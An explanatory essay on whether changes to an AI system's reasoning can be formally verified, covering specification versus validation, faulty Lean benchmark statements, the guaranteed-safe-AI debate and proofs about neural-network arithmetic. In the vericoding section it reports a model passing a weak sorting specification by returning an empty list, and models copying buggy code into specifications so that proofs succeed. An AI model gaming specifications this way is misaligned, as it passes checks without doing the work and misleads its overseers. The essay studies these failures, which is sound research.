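# Verifying cognitive upgrades without a formal specification of better reasoning

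## What verification checks and what a cognitive upgrade changes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system has a stated property. Companies apply it to processors, operating systems and other code in which even a rare error would be serious. AI safety researchers have asked whether it could also apply to changes in an AI system's reasoning, made either by the system itself or by its developers. A cognitive upgrade is any change to such a system's weights, code, tools or axioms that is meant to improve its reasoning. The system before the change is the predecessor and the system after it is the successor, terms that *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description on self-modifying agents, also uses.

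A proof needs a statement to prove. That statement is easy to write for some parts of an upgrade, but there is no agreed way to write it for others.

### Model, specification and proof

Verification requires a model of the system, a specification, and a proof that the model satisfies the specification. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes this as M ⊨ P, or "M satisfies P". The model M is a mathematical description of what the system does. For an ordinary program, the source code can serve as M because the programming language gives each line an exact meaning. The specification P is a property stated in mathematical language precise enough for it to be proved or disproved. In Wing's example, M is a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to avoid interfering with each other, and P is "deadlock free", meaning that the parts never get stuck waiting for one another. If M's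 behavior depends on its surroundings, the verifier adds a description E of the environment, and the claim becomes E, M ⊨ P.

The proof is a chain of steps that a small program, the proof checker, can verify mechanically. Its advantage over testing is that it can cover every possible input, while each test tries only one. Even a program that handles only lists of ten 32-bit integers has 2^320 possible inputs, about 2 × 10^96, which is too many for any test suite to try.

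The guarantee covers only what the model includes. If a program's source code is proved to have some property, a faulty translation into machine code can still break that property. *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound* (2015) addresses this gap for Milawa, a program that finds and checks proofs, by extending the proof down to the machine code.

### A sorting program that does not sort

Suppose a program should take a list of whole numbers and return it in ascending order. A first specification might require that, for any two positions in the output, the earlier item is no larger than the later one. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. A correct one-line proof can therefore show that a useless program meets the specification.

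The repair is a second condition, "the output is a rearrangement of the input". An exercise from the University of Toronto spells this out as a count. With L for the input and L′ for the output, the full specification is:

- for every integer n, n occurs as many times in L′ as in L;
- for all positions i ≤ j in L′, L′(i) ≤ L′(j).

Returning the empty list now fails for every input except the empty list. The counting condition is not enough on its own either, because a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. But a collection of integers has exactly one ascending arrangement, so any two programs that meet both conditions return the same answer to every input.

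Language models find this sort of loophole in practice. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One specification was for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required, in effect, that a number x be in the output exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the output. A model answered with the empty list and a valid proof. When the output is empty, both sides of that condition are false for every x, so the condition holds. Any ascending selection from the input without repeats would also pass. The specification needed two conditions, one that the output contain the same numbers as the input and one that no number occur twice. A comment in the same file gave a worked example with the expected answer 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123, and running the program on it would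 have shown that it was wrong. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand, they judged roughly 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent poor translations from a different proof language.

A theorem can omit important behavior even when its proof is long. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a machine-checked theorem about a program that sorts the values at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The theorem establishes that the program finishes successfully and that the output has the same length as the input, but not that the values are in the correct order. The proof still had to cover both sorting phases because the program reaches its result only after they succeed.

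Verification means showing that a system satisfies a given specification, and validation means judging whether the specification expresses what its writers wanted. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) phrase these as "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" Their example of a validation error is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can score highly by dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes validation a separate step, after specifying the properties and before building and verifying the system.

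Russell and colleagues think a proof cannot replace validation, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition against which to prove anything. The sorting example supports this on a small scale. Someone can prove that the repaired specification allows only one answer (ascending, with duplicates kept), but must still judge whether the user had that answer in mind.

### Four kinds of upgrade

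Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and retraining changes them in bulk. In one sense the verifier has a complete model of the network, since every weight is on file and the arithmetic that combines them is exactly defined. But nobody chose the weights to express a rule. Wing likens a deep network to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write. It is also unclear what "for all inputs" should cover. The network has to work on real-world data, and describing those data is a specification problem of its own.

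Agent code is the program around the network that assembles prompts, stores memories and decides what to run next. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) lists code patches and rewritten prompts among the updates that agents now propose for themselves, along with new checkpoints (saved sets of weights) and new policies for using tools. Code has an exact meaning, and people have already used proofs to adopt reasoning upgrades of this kind. According to Kookamara, the project's home site, Milawa starts from a simple proof checker, A. Its developers use A to verify a second checker B, then B to verify C, and so on up to a full theorem prover that searches for proofs itself. They prove that each new checker accepts only formulas that A accepts. This is a preservation property, a specification that the successor still does something the predecessor had to do. It does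 not require the successor to be better. A checker that rejected every formula would satisfy it, much as the empty list satisfied "in order", and the theorem does not cover the later checkers' ability to search for proofs, which is the reason for wanting them.

A new tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, can change a system's conclusions while leaving its own weights and code almost unchanged. In Wing's notation, the upgrade changes E. A theorem about the successor's conclusions then depends on an assumption about the tool, for instance that the calculator returns correct answers, and is only as reliable as that assumption.

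Axioms are the statements that a reasoning system may use without proof. A new axiom can let the system reach conclusions that faster searching never would. A bad one can introduce a contradiction, and in ordinary logic a single contradiction lets the system derive every statement. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) counts new axiom schemas (templates that each yield many axioms) among the changes that a system might make to itself, and proposes that such changes carry proofs. Amin's worked example changes an interpreter, the program that evaluates expressions, and requires the change to be a conservative extension, meaning that expressions that already had a value must keep it. A change that lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, is accepted because existing expressions keep their values, so (+ 1 2) is still 3. A change that doubles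 every numerical result is rejected because it cannot be proved to meet the requirement.

Logicians also use the term "conservative extension" for a larger set of axioms that proves no new statements in the old vocabulary. This requirement rules out any axiom that would settle a question that could be stated in the old vocabulary but not answered from the old axioms, and settling such questions is often the reason for adding an axiom.

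### Why ask for a proof first

A more efficient algorithm helps a system in everything it does afterwards, but a change that subtly alters its goals does lasting harm by its present standards. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk* (2009) therefore calls self-modification "a very sensitive and very important action". *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) goes further and argues that improved AIs would threaten their unimproved originals the way smarter-than-human AIs threaten humans, so most systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to do so. A proof that the successor keeps the predecessor's goals would weaken that reason, provided someone could state those goals.

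The predecessor also cannot settle the matter by predicting the successor's actions in detail, because if it could predict a smarter system that well, it would already be as smart. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the Vingean principle and concludes that a self-improving agent must reason about its successors in abstract terms. The report treats formal proof as the best available model of such reasoning, but says that real systems probably would not base their behavior entirely on proofs. The purest example of the proof-based approach is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

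Repeated upgrades give developers a further reason to want proof. Suppose a checking procedure wrongly accepts 1 percent of unsafe changes, each independently of the others. After 100 unsafe proposals, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires that the false acceptance rates over all proposals add up to a finite total, and that the system keep accepting improvements indefinitely. Error rates of 1 percent, 1/4 percent, 1/9 percent and so on would meet the first requirement, because their total never exceeds about 1.6 percent. Any constant rate above zero fails it, because the total grows without limit. A proof brings the rate to zero, but only for the property it proves.

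A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed upgrades. It is sound if it never accepts an upgrade that lacks the required property, and complete if it never rejects one that has it. Moser and colleagues write J for the true quality of a system and define soundness as "if the gate accepts q in place of p, then J(q) > J(p)", with completeness as the converse. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Both also depend on which property is required. For example, a gate that is sound for "the output is in order" can accept a sorting program that always returns an empty list.

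Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* argues that people can delegate this problem to an AI rather than solve it in advance, because an AI with human-level reasoning is also human-level at assessing whether a system is reliable. That may well be right about the AI's judgment, but the AI would be applying its own notion of "reliable", and its developers would have no formula to compare that notion with.

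### One upgrade, four claims

A hypothetical AI research assistant does calculations, solves technical problems and proposes hypotheses for experiments. Its developers retrain the weights, rewrite some of the code, and make four claims about the result. In the table, Old is the predecessor and New is the successor.

| Claim | Candidate formula | What somebody must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic stays correct | For all integers a and b, New's answer to "a + b" equals a + b, and likewise for the other operations | Nothing beyond the usual definitions |
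| Compute stays within a limit | For all inputs x, steps(New, x) ≤ B | The number B and a way of counting steps |
| It solves more problems | solved(New, T) > solved(Old, T) | A set of problems T and a test for "solved" |
| It chooses better hypotheses | quality(New's choice) > quality(Old's choice) | A definition of quality |

The first two translate directly. Bursuc and colleagues specify addition for binary numbers written as lists of digits, lowest digit first. The specification requires that the output be a list of binary digits and that value(add(v, w)) = value(v) + value(w). For example, the list 1, 0, 1 has the value 5 and 1, 1 has the value 3, so an output of 0, 0, 0, 1, which has the value 8, is correct. The compute limit is equally definite once the developers pick a number. Proving either claim about a particular system is a separate task and can be hard.

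To turn "solves more problems" into a formula, someone has to fix a set of problems, T. A stricter version would require New to solve every problem in T that Old solves, and at least one more. Neither version covers problems outside T, where the developers presumably hope for most of the benefit.

The last row looks like a formula, but "quality" is undefined. If quality means fit to past data, a hypothesis that merely lists the data scores best. If it means probability of being true, a vague hypothesis such as "some factor affects the outcome" does. Both definitions accept a useless answer, as with the empty list. More careful proposals use utility or compression, but none has become an accepted statement of what makes one hypothesis better than another. The unspecified remainder is whatever people mean by "reasons better" that no accepted formal specification captures.

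*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds the same division in automated research. Carrying out research is checkable because code runs and benchmarks give scores, but choosing its direction is the standard example of a task with no such check, and no workaround is yet nearly as reliable as running the code. The survey does acknowledge that the ability to judge a proposed direction can be measured. SoundnessBench, for example, pairs 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from submissions to a machine learning conference, with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Twelve leading models rated the proposals too optimistically. The benchmark measures agreement with reviewers, which is useful but falls short of defining a good hypothesis.

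Checks on self-improving robots have a similar limit. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) distinguishes between checking whether a candidate update runs correctly, whether it fixes the problem that prompted it, and whether it preserves existing capabilities. An update can pass all three checks without improving later performance, so that improvement has to be tested with an independent evaluation.

### Three ways to fall short

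An attempt to verify an upgrade can fail because nobody has formally stated the property to check, as with "chooses better hypotheses". Wing notes that researchers have yet to formalize transparency and ethics, and perhaps never will, and concludes that verification of AI systems "will be limited to what can be formalized".

It can also fail because somebody has stated the wrong property, as with the empty list and the vacuum cleaner. False assumptions cause the same kind of failure. Russell and colleagues point out that a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behavior satisfies ψ", so even when ψ is the right property, the theorem is no help if φ is false. For example, if a proof that the research assistant's arithmetic is correct assumes that its new calculator tool is correct, a faulty calculator will produce wrong sums even though the theorem is still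 true.

Developers may also choose the right property and be unable to prove it. Suppose they require that the successor, which reasons from the same axioms as the predecessor, never derive 0 = 1. This requirement is exact and clearly desirable. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the predecessor cannot prove from the shared axioms that the successor meets the requirement. Russell and colleagues highlight this obstacle for self-modifying systems and leave open whether it can be overcome.

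Better proof tools help only when the property to be proved is right but unproved. In that case, a gate that requires a proof rejects the upgrade, which slows progress somewhat but does no other harm. If the property is wrong, the gate accepts an upgrade with a valid proof, and nothing in the process warns developers of the mistake. If nobody has stated a property, the gate has nothing to check, and developers rely on tests, judgment, or a property they can state, which may be the wrong one.

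## How formal specifications are written and how they go wrong

Software engineers have been writing formal specifications of ordinary programs for about half a century. They have succeeded with a few kinds of system and made little progress with most others.

### What specifiable systems have in common

Galois is a research contractor that works on proofs for parsers, cryptography and communication protocols, as Dodds describes in *Proofs in the Wild* (2024). Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* lists five traits that useful formal specifications tend to share:

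- They are mathematically clean, meaning that a fairly simple set of mathematical ideas is enough to write them.
- They are easy to reason about, so people can learn about the system from the specification without examining the system itself.
- They are encapsulated. The system has a clear inside and outside, and the specification describes what happens at the boundary.
- The system's designers and users broadly agree that it should match the specification.
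- They are stable under change, so a small change to the system does not require much rewriting.

Compilers have all five. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and its specification requires the machine code to behave as the original program does. The boundary lies between the input file and the output file, and hardly anyone disputes the requirement. The requirement also stays the same when the compiler changes, because a compiler with a better optimization must still preserve the program's behavior. Microkernels, the small cores of some operating systems, are similar, since they offer a short list of operations to the programs running on them. Researchers have verified the compiler CompCert and the microkernel seL4.

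Galois proposes that once a good specification exists, verifying a system is merely expensive. On this view, a large enough team could verify GCC, a widely used compiler, for less than about $2.4 billion, but couldn't start on a web browser because nobody can state formally what one is.

"Reasons better" does poorly on every trait. A clean definition would have to compare two systems across all the questions they might face. If the successor solves three more physics problems than the predecessor and two fewer legal ones, somebody has to decide how much each kind of problem matters, and that choice can't be derived mathematically. If the developers choose weights and find that the overall score has risen from 71 to 74, that number is hard to reason from, because a user can learn almost nothing from it about whether to trust the successor's answer to a particular question. A compiler's specification,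 by contrast, applies to every program it compiles.

An AI research assistant is also hard to encapsulate. Developers can draw a boundary around the text that enters and leaves it, but whether it chose a good hypothesis may depend on an experiment run months later. Users also disagree about what they want. One scientist prefers a hypothesis that will probably be confirmed, while another prefers a long shot that would teach more if true.

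Stability may be the hardest trait to get, because a cognitive upgrade is meant to change how the system reasons. A specification that describes the method, such as "considers three alternatives before answering", could reject a successor that finds the right answer directly. One that describes only results on a fixed set of problems can't distinguish the original system from its successor once both solve them all.

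None of this applies to the research assistant's arithmetic, which is as easy to specify as a compiler. Galois finds the same mixture in most software, with a core that obeys some formal specification and a surrounding region where it is unclear what the system should do. Galois also cautions that systems count as naturally specifiable only relative to today's tools, which took decades to invent. Better tools could make more systems specifiable, so the failure of "reasons better" on these five traits today does not show that it can never be defined.

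### The PDF format

PDF looks easy to specify formally because it has a published standard, an association that maintains it, a vast number of example files and many programs that read them. Galois spent several years trying to formalize it for SafeDocs, a project of the US defense research agency DARPA. Galois worked closely with the PDF Association and built a new language, DaeDaLus, for describing document formats.

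The specification they ended up with did not describe what real PDF readers do or settle what they should do. The cause was largely commercial. If a file fails to open, people blame the reader rather than the program that made the file, so every reader tries to repair broken files. Each does so slightly differently, so two readers can interpret the same file differently. Galois could identify some files in a large collection as good and some as malicious, but it could not classify most of them. A strict specification would reject files that people open every day, and a lenient one would have to favor some readers' repairs over others'.

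More proof effort would not have helped, because the problem was a lack of agreement. Galois has the same problem on a smaller scale with its clients, whose specification may be a two-slide presentation or 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose. When its staff report that a system departs from the document, the client may answer that the difference does not matter or that the design changed six months ago. When staff ask whether the specification should allow some unusual behavior, clients often have not thought about it. Writing a formal specification forces people to make decisions they had not needed to make before. AI developers would face similar questions, such as how much worse a successor system may become at one task in exchange for improvement at another.

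### Theorems that state the wrong thing

Even people who know exactly what they want can specify it incorrectly. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman note in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) that the seL4 team had to revise its formal specifications extensively to match the intended behavior. They also cite studies of industrial verification in which a substantial share of the problems found during proof attempts were defects in the specification.

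Formal specifications also go wrong in mathematics, where intentions are usually clearer than in software. Researchers examined five benchmarks that test AI systems on proving theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each benchmark pairs problems in ordinary language with formal statements. Automatic checkers searched 13 versions of these benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, a machine-checkable certificate confirmed the fault, for example by giving a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These totals are not error rates, because several versions contain the same problems and many warnings are harmless. One benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398 confirmed faults.

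Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Lean gives every arithmetic expression a value, so for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement "a − b + b = a" is therefore false for natural numbers, since the left side equals 3 when a = 2 and b = 3.

Other faults are mathematical. One ProverBench problem concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1, and the solutions satisfy u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The published problem swaps x and u, giving x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. This fails for the solution x = 0, y = 1, where u = 1. The correct left-hand side is 1, which is (2 + √3)⁰, but the published one is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3 for any natural number n. The formal version also fails to state that u = y − 2x, so u can be any whole number.

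A mistake can also make a theorem too easy. A problem in CombiBench, another of the five, involved the shortest period of a repeating sequence. An early formal version required that no smaller number be a period but did not exclude zero. Every sequence has period zero, because shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them.

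An error of this kind occurred in a research problem, number 124 in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than the one Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI prover built by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of it.

These two sorts of error look different to whoever runs the prover. An overly weak statement yields a valid proof, so the result looks like a success. A false statement yields no proof, but neither does a correct one if the prover is not good enough. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 20 problems with confirmed faults that made them unprovable. Two AI provers solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two, so the faulty statements had caused some of the failures. A gate that demands a proof would reject an upgrade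 whether the specification was false or the prover was too weak, and the developers could spend months improving the prover when they should have been checking the specification.

AI can help find such errors, but it raises many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its reports were right. A human expert still had to decide which reports to believe.

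### How well AI proves and how well it specifies

The vericoding benchmark gives models specifications and tests only whether they can write programs and prove that the programs meet them. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications in three languages and gave nine models the ones that passed quality checks, usually with five attempts at each. The table gives the main results, from September 2025.

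| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Automatic solvers do much of the proof work in Dafny, which partly explains its lead. On an older Dafny benchmark, where the program already exists and the model adds what the proof needs, the best single-model score rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent about a year later. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figures in the table are probably well below what current models can do.

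On one group of problems, Bursuc and colleagues also gave the models a plain-language description of what the program was for, but it made no significant difference. That makes sense if the models were working to satisfy the formal specification, which already contained everything the proof checker would test. The description would matter mainly where the specification was wrong, and there a model could pass by ignoring it.

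Studies of specification writing have reached very different results. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write Lean specifications for 188 problems from VERINA, a benchmark with human-curated specifications. The system drafted each specification along with about ten test cases. For each test input, the draft had to accept the right answer and reject every wrong answer that a random search could find.

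One draft specification was for a program that checks whether a list is sorted, allowing for rotation (so 3, 4, 1, 2 counts). It required the list to have this property if the program answered "true", but placed no condition on the answer "false". The search tried "false" for the list 1, 2, 3, and this wrong answer met the specification. A program that always answered "false" would also have met it. The corrected specification required "true" exactly when the list has the property.

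Of the final specifications, 150 were logically equivalent to VERINA's. Another 33 differed in ways that Feng and colleagues judged defensible, and in 16 of those the error was in VERINA's version. Two others imposed an extra requirement, such as a rule for breaking ties, and three were wrong. About 97 percent were therefore acceptable, which leaves an error rate of about 3 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for VERINA. The same testing method found 18 faulty entries among the 161 in CLEVER, a similar benchmark.

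However, the method depends on knowing the right answers. It also assumes that each input has only one right answer, since otherwise the search would count good alternatives as errors. Both conditions hold for typical programming exercises but not for "propose a useful hypothesis", which has many acceptable answers that nobody has listed. The tests also missed the three wrong specifications, because all the examples happened to satisfy the mistaken conditions.

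Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, set three models a harder task, using 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests. Of these, 903 gave wrong answers. The models received a program and the contest's description of the task, without being told whether the program worked, and wrote a specification for it. If a program is faulty, verifying it against a faithful specification should fail. The researchers' automatic test classed the specification as faithful for only 24 to 26 percent of the faulty programs.

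The low figure has several causes. Many specifications contained syntax errors, and the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The automatic test could not classify 303 of the specifications written by GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, and some of those may have been good. When people checked a sample of 50 specifications from that model, they judged 15 faithful, compared with seven for the automatic test.

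Mistakes that let a faulty program through were less common but more informative. Across the three models, 185 specifications passed verification on faulty programs. Of these, 74 were too weak to expose the bug. In the other 111, the code misled the model into writing the bug into the specification as a requirement. The stronger model made fewer of these errors, 33 in all, but 27 of them were of the second kind.

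One contest problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step, and the task is to count the cells in the nth diamond. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. Given the problem as well, it wrote the step-by-step definition, and the prover could not show that the formula agrees with it. The second specification is more useful because the first, being a copy, would have passed even if the formula had been wrong. A developer who selects specifications by whether the proof succeeds will therefore tend to keep the copies.

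Cognitive upgrades carry a serious risk that the specification will describe how the successor already behaves. This can happen if the successor writes the specification for its own reasoning, or if a model derives one by examining the successor. A proof that the successor meets this specification would be valid, but it wouldn't show whether the behavior is an improvement.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, show how hard it is to measure how well language models write specifications. They tested specifications for 164 programming problems by having an AI prover show, case by case, that each one accepts known correct answers. The best model's specifications passed the full test 28 percent of the time. Specifications written and reviewed by human experts passed the stage with correct answers only 30 percent of the time,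 so the prover's failures lowered both scores. The results are therefore better evidence of how the best model compares with experts than of how often either is right.

These results suggest that AI can reliably specify small, well-described programs when it has good examples to test against. They give much less reason to trust a specification that AI writes for a system whose correct behavior is in doubt. Galois expects that once proofs are easy to produce, verified compilers and microkernels will soon follow, and progress will then stall for lack of further specifications. The measurements are consistent with that forecast, but they come from short exercises and do not test it directly.

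### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to specify much more than software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

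"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything that humans might want in every context. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties, such as a robot never colliding with anything, and engineers already write these routinely. Specifications become harder to write as a system's task becomes more open-ended. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a detailed model of what people will do with the advice, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

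Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody has a proof about how any engineered system will behave in the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not cause it to fail. The proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson also argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

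In a reply published with Dickson's article, a reader objects that Dickson is attacking something more ambitious than the actual proposals, which include DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That property is narrower than harmlessness. The reader has a point, because the rule "never produce a sequence on this list" is exact and can be checked without simulating a human body. But the rule does not protect against a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list, and a capable AI system might design one. The dispute is partly about which property people need, and Dickson's objection is strongest against broad properties such as harmlessness.

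Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be imperfect and want the guarantee to reflect that. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

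Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replies that this only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for randomized software testing, would rather list the specific threats and ask why each would or would not materialize. He also distinguishes the properties people care about, the specification, the program and the real world, with a gap between each and the next. A proof closes the gap between the specification and the program. Explicit assumptions help only if someone can check them, and nobody yet knows how to check assumptions about human behavior to the standard a proof would need.

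Even a system that fully satisfies a safety specification may not reason better, because the specification need not require improvement. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to be something a system could satisfy completely, so that there is no pressure to keep pushing for more. One example is a limit such as "never produce a sequence on this list". A synthesizer that refuses every order meets this limit, and so can a successor that reasons worse than its predecessor. To claim an improvement, developers need a scale on which to compare the two systems, and a safety limit does not provide one.

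## Preserved arithmetic and bounded resource use as provable claims

The research assistant's arithmetic needs no such scale, because a sum is either right or wrong. Computers commonly store whole numbers in 64 bits, which allows 2^64 different values, and a total that is too large wraps around and starts again from zero. If New(a, b) is the successor's answer when it adds a and b, the claim is:

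for all a and b from 0 to 2^64 − 1, New(a, b) = (a + b) mod 2^64

Here "mod 2^64" means the remainder after dividing by 2^64. There are 2^128 pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years.

### A proof of addition

A conventional adder works in binary the way people add on paper, one column at a time from the right. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two bits in column i, counting from 0, and let cᵢ be the carry into that column, with c₀ = 0. The column produces a sum bit sᵢ and a carry cᵢ₊₁ such that

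aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 2cᵢ₊₁

Three bits have only eight combinations, so anyone can check this by hand. For example, 1 + 1 + 0 gives a sum bit of 0 and a carry of 1.

The rest is an induction. Let A(k), B(k) and S(k) be the numbers formed by the lowest k bits of a, b and the output. The claim is that after k columns

A(k) + B(k) = S(k) + 2^k · c_k

When k = 0, every term is zero. If the claim holds for some k, the next column adds 2^k(a_k + b_k) to the left side, so

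A(k+1) + B(k+1) = S(k) + 2^k(a_k + b_k + c_k) = S(k) + 2^k(s_k + 2c_(k+1)) = S(k+1) + 2^(k+1) · c_(k+1)

which is the claim for k + 1. After 64 columns, a + b = S(64) + 2^64 · c₆₄. The adder drops the last carry and returns S(64). Since S(64) is less than 2^64, it is the required remainder. Eight cases and a line of algebra have replaced 2^128 tests.

This works because column i reads only its own two bits and the incoming carry. Someone who can only submit pairs and read the answers can't use that fact, and won't detect a system that is wrong on a single pair until they try that pair. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows more generally that a verifier that treats a model as a black box and never approves a faulty one needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are inputs. A proof that avoids this has to use something about how the system works inside, and retraining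 a neural network doesn't produce structure as convenient as columns.

### A network that adds column by column

One solution is to make the network work one column at a time. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) does this with an 873-million-parameter model that reads images and text, plus an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. An ordinary program lays out the sum on a grid and shows the network three cells at a time. The network returns a digit and a carry. The program writes them down and moves to the next column, passing nothing else from one step to the next.

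Addition then has only 242 possible views (two cells, each holding one of eleven symbols including a blank, with or without a carry). A network that is right on all 242 is right on sums of any length, by much the same induction as before. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, then ran the network on all 2,446 views needed for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It passed every one, whereas the model without the adapter passed 12. The full check took three and a half minutes on a laptop.

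The restriction to three cells is essential. A language model normally rereads everything it has written so far, so each step can depend on all the earlier ones. Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests is enough in that case, because some model will pass every test in the set and still make a mistake on a longer problem. For example, a model could contain a component whose influence grows with the length of the text and changes the answer only when the text is longer than any in the tests. The theorem concerns testing, so it doesn't rule out a proof based on a particular model's weights.

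Rounding is a further complication because hardware does not calculate exactly. The network scores every possible output and chooses the highest. The right output always led by at least 3.02, so rounding errors can't change the choice if they move each score by less than half of that, 1.51. Processing several views at once moved scores by at most 1.09 in the tests. But compressing an earlier version to 4 bits per weight turned some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9. A proof about a network may therefore not hold for a compressed copy, even though many developers would regard the two as the same model.

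Mohsenvand also compared the system with ten other language models on 220 long sums and products. The system answered all 220 correctly, and the best of the others, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 217 right. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its right ones, and nobody can predict which problem it will get wrong next.

The guarantee depends on the program that lays out the problem, which Mohsenvand tested but did not verify in Lean. It also applies only after somebody has written down the calculation. A conversational version of the network turned about 7 percent of word problems into the wrong calculation, which it then carried out exactly.

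### Bound propagation

Most networks don't divide into steps with a few hundred possible inputs. The main technique for verifying such networks is bound propagation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes several versions of it. The verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range that must contain the output. If every value in that range satisfies the property, the property holds for every input in the starting ranges.

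Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer calculates y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, the output is z = y₁ + y₂, and the developers want to prove that z never exceeds 3. Each of y₁ and y₂ lies between −2 and 2. The simplest method adds these two ranges and puts z between −4 and 4, which is too wide to prove the claim. But z = 2x₁, so it never exceeds 2. The calculated range is too wide because adding the ranges treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, when they depend on the same inputs and can't both equal 2.

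A method called CROWN avoids the mistake by writing each bound as a formula in the original inputs. In this example, x₂ cancels, which gives the exact range, −2 to 2. Real networks also contain functions whose graphs bend, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. CROWN encloses each of these graphs between two straight lines, so the bounds become somewhat loose again.

Another remedy, branch and bound, splits the problem into parts and computes bounds for each. When x₂ is between 0 and 1, y₁ is between −1 and 2 and y₂ is between −2 and 1, so z is at most 3. When x₂ is between −1 and 0, the two ranges swap and the limit is again 3. Since the property holds on both halves, it holds everywhere.

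A verifier with loose bounds is still sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, but it may have to answer "unknown". A gate that relied on it would then reject some good upgrades, even though the developers had stated the right property. Branch and bound can keep dividing the problem until it reaches a definite answer, but the number of pieces may grow exponentially. Deciding whether a ReLU network is robust is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

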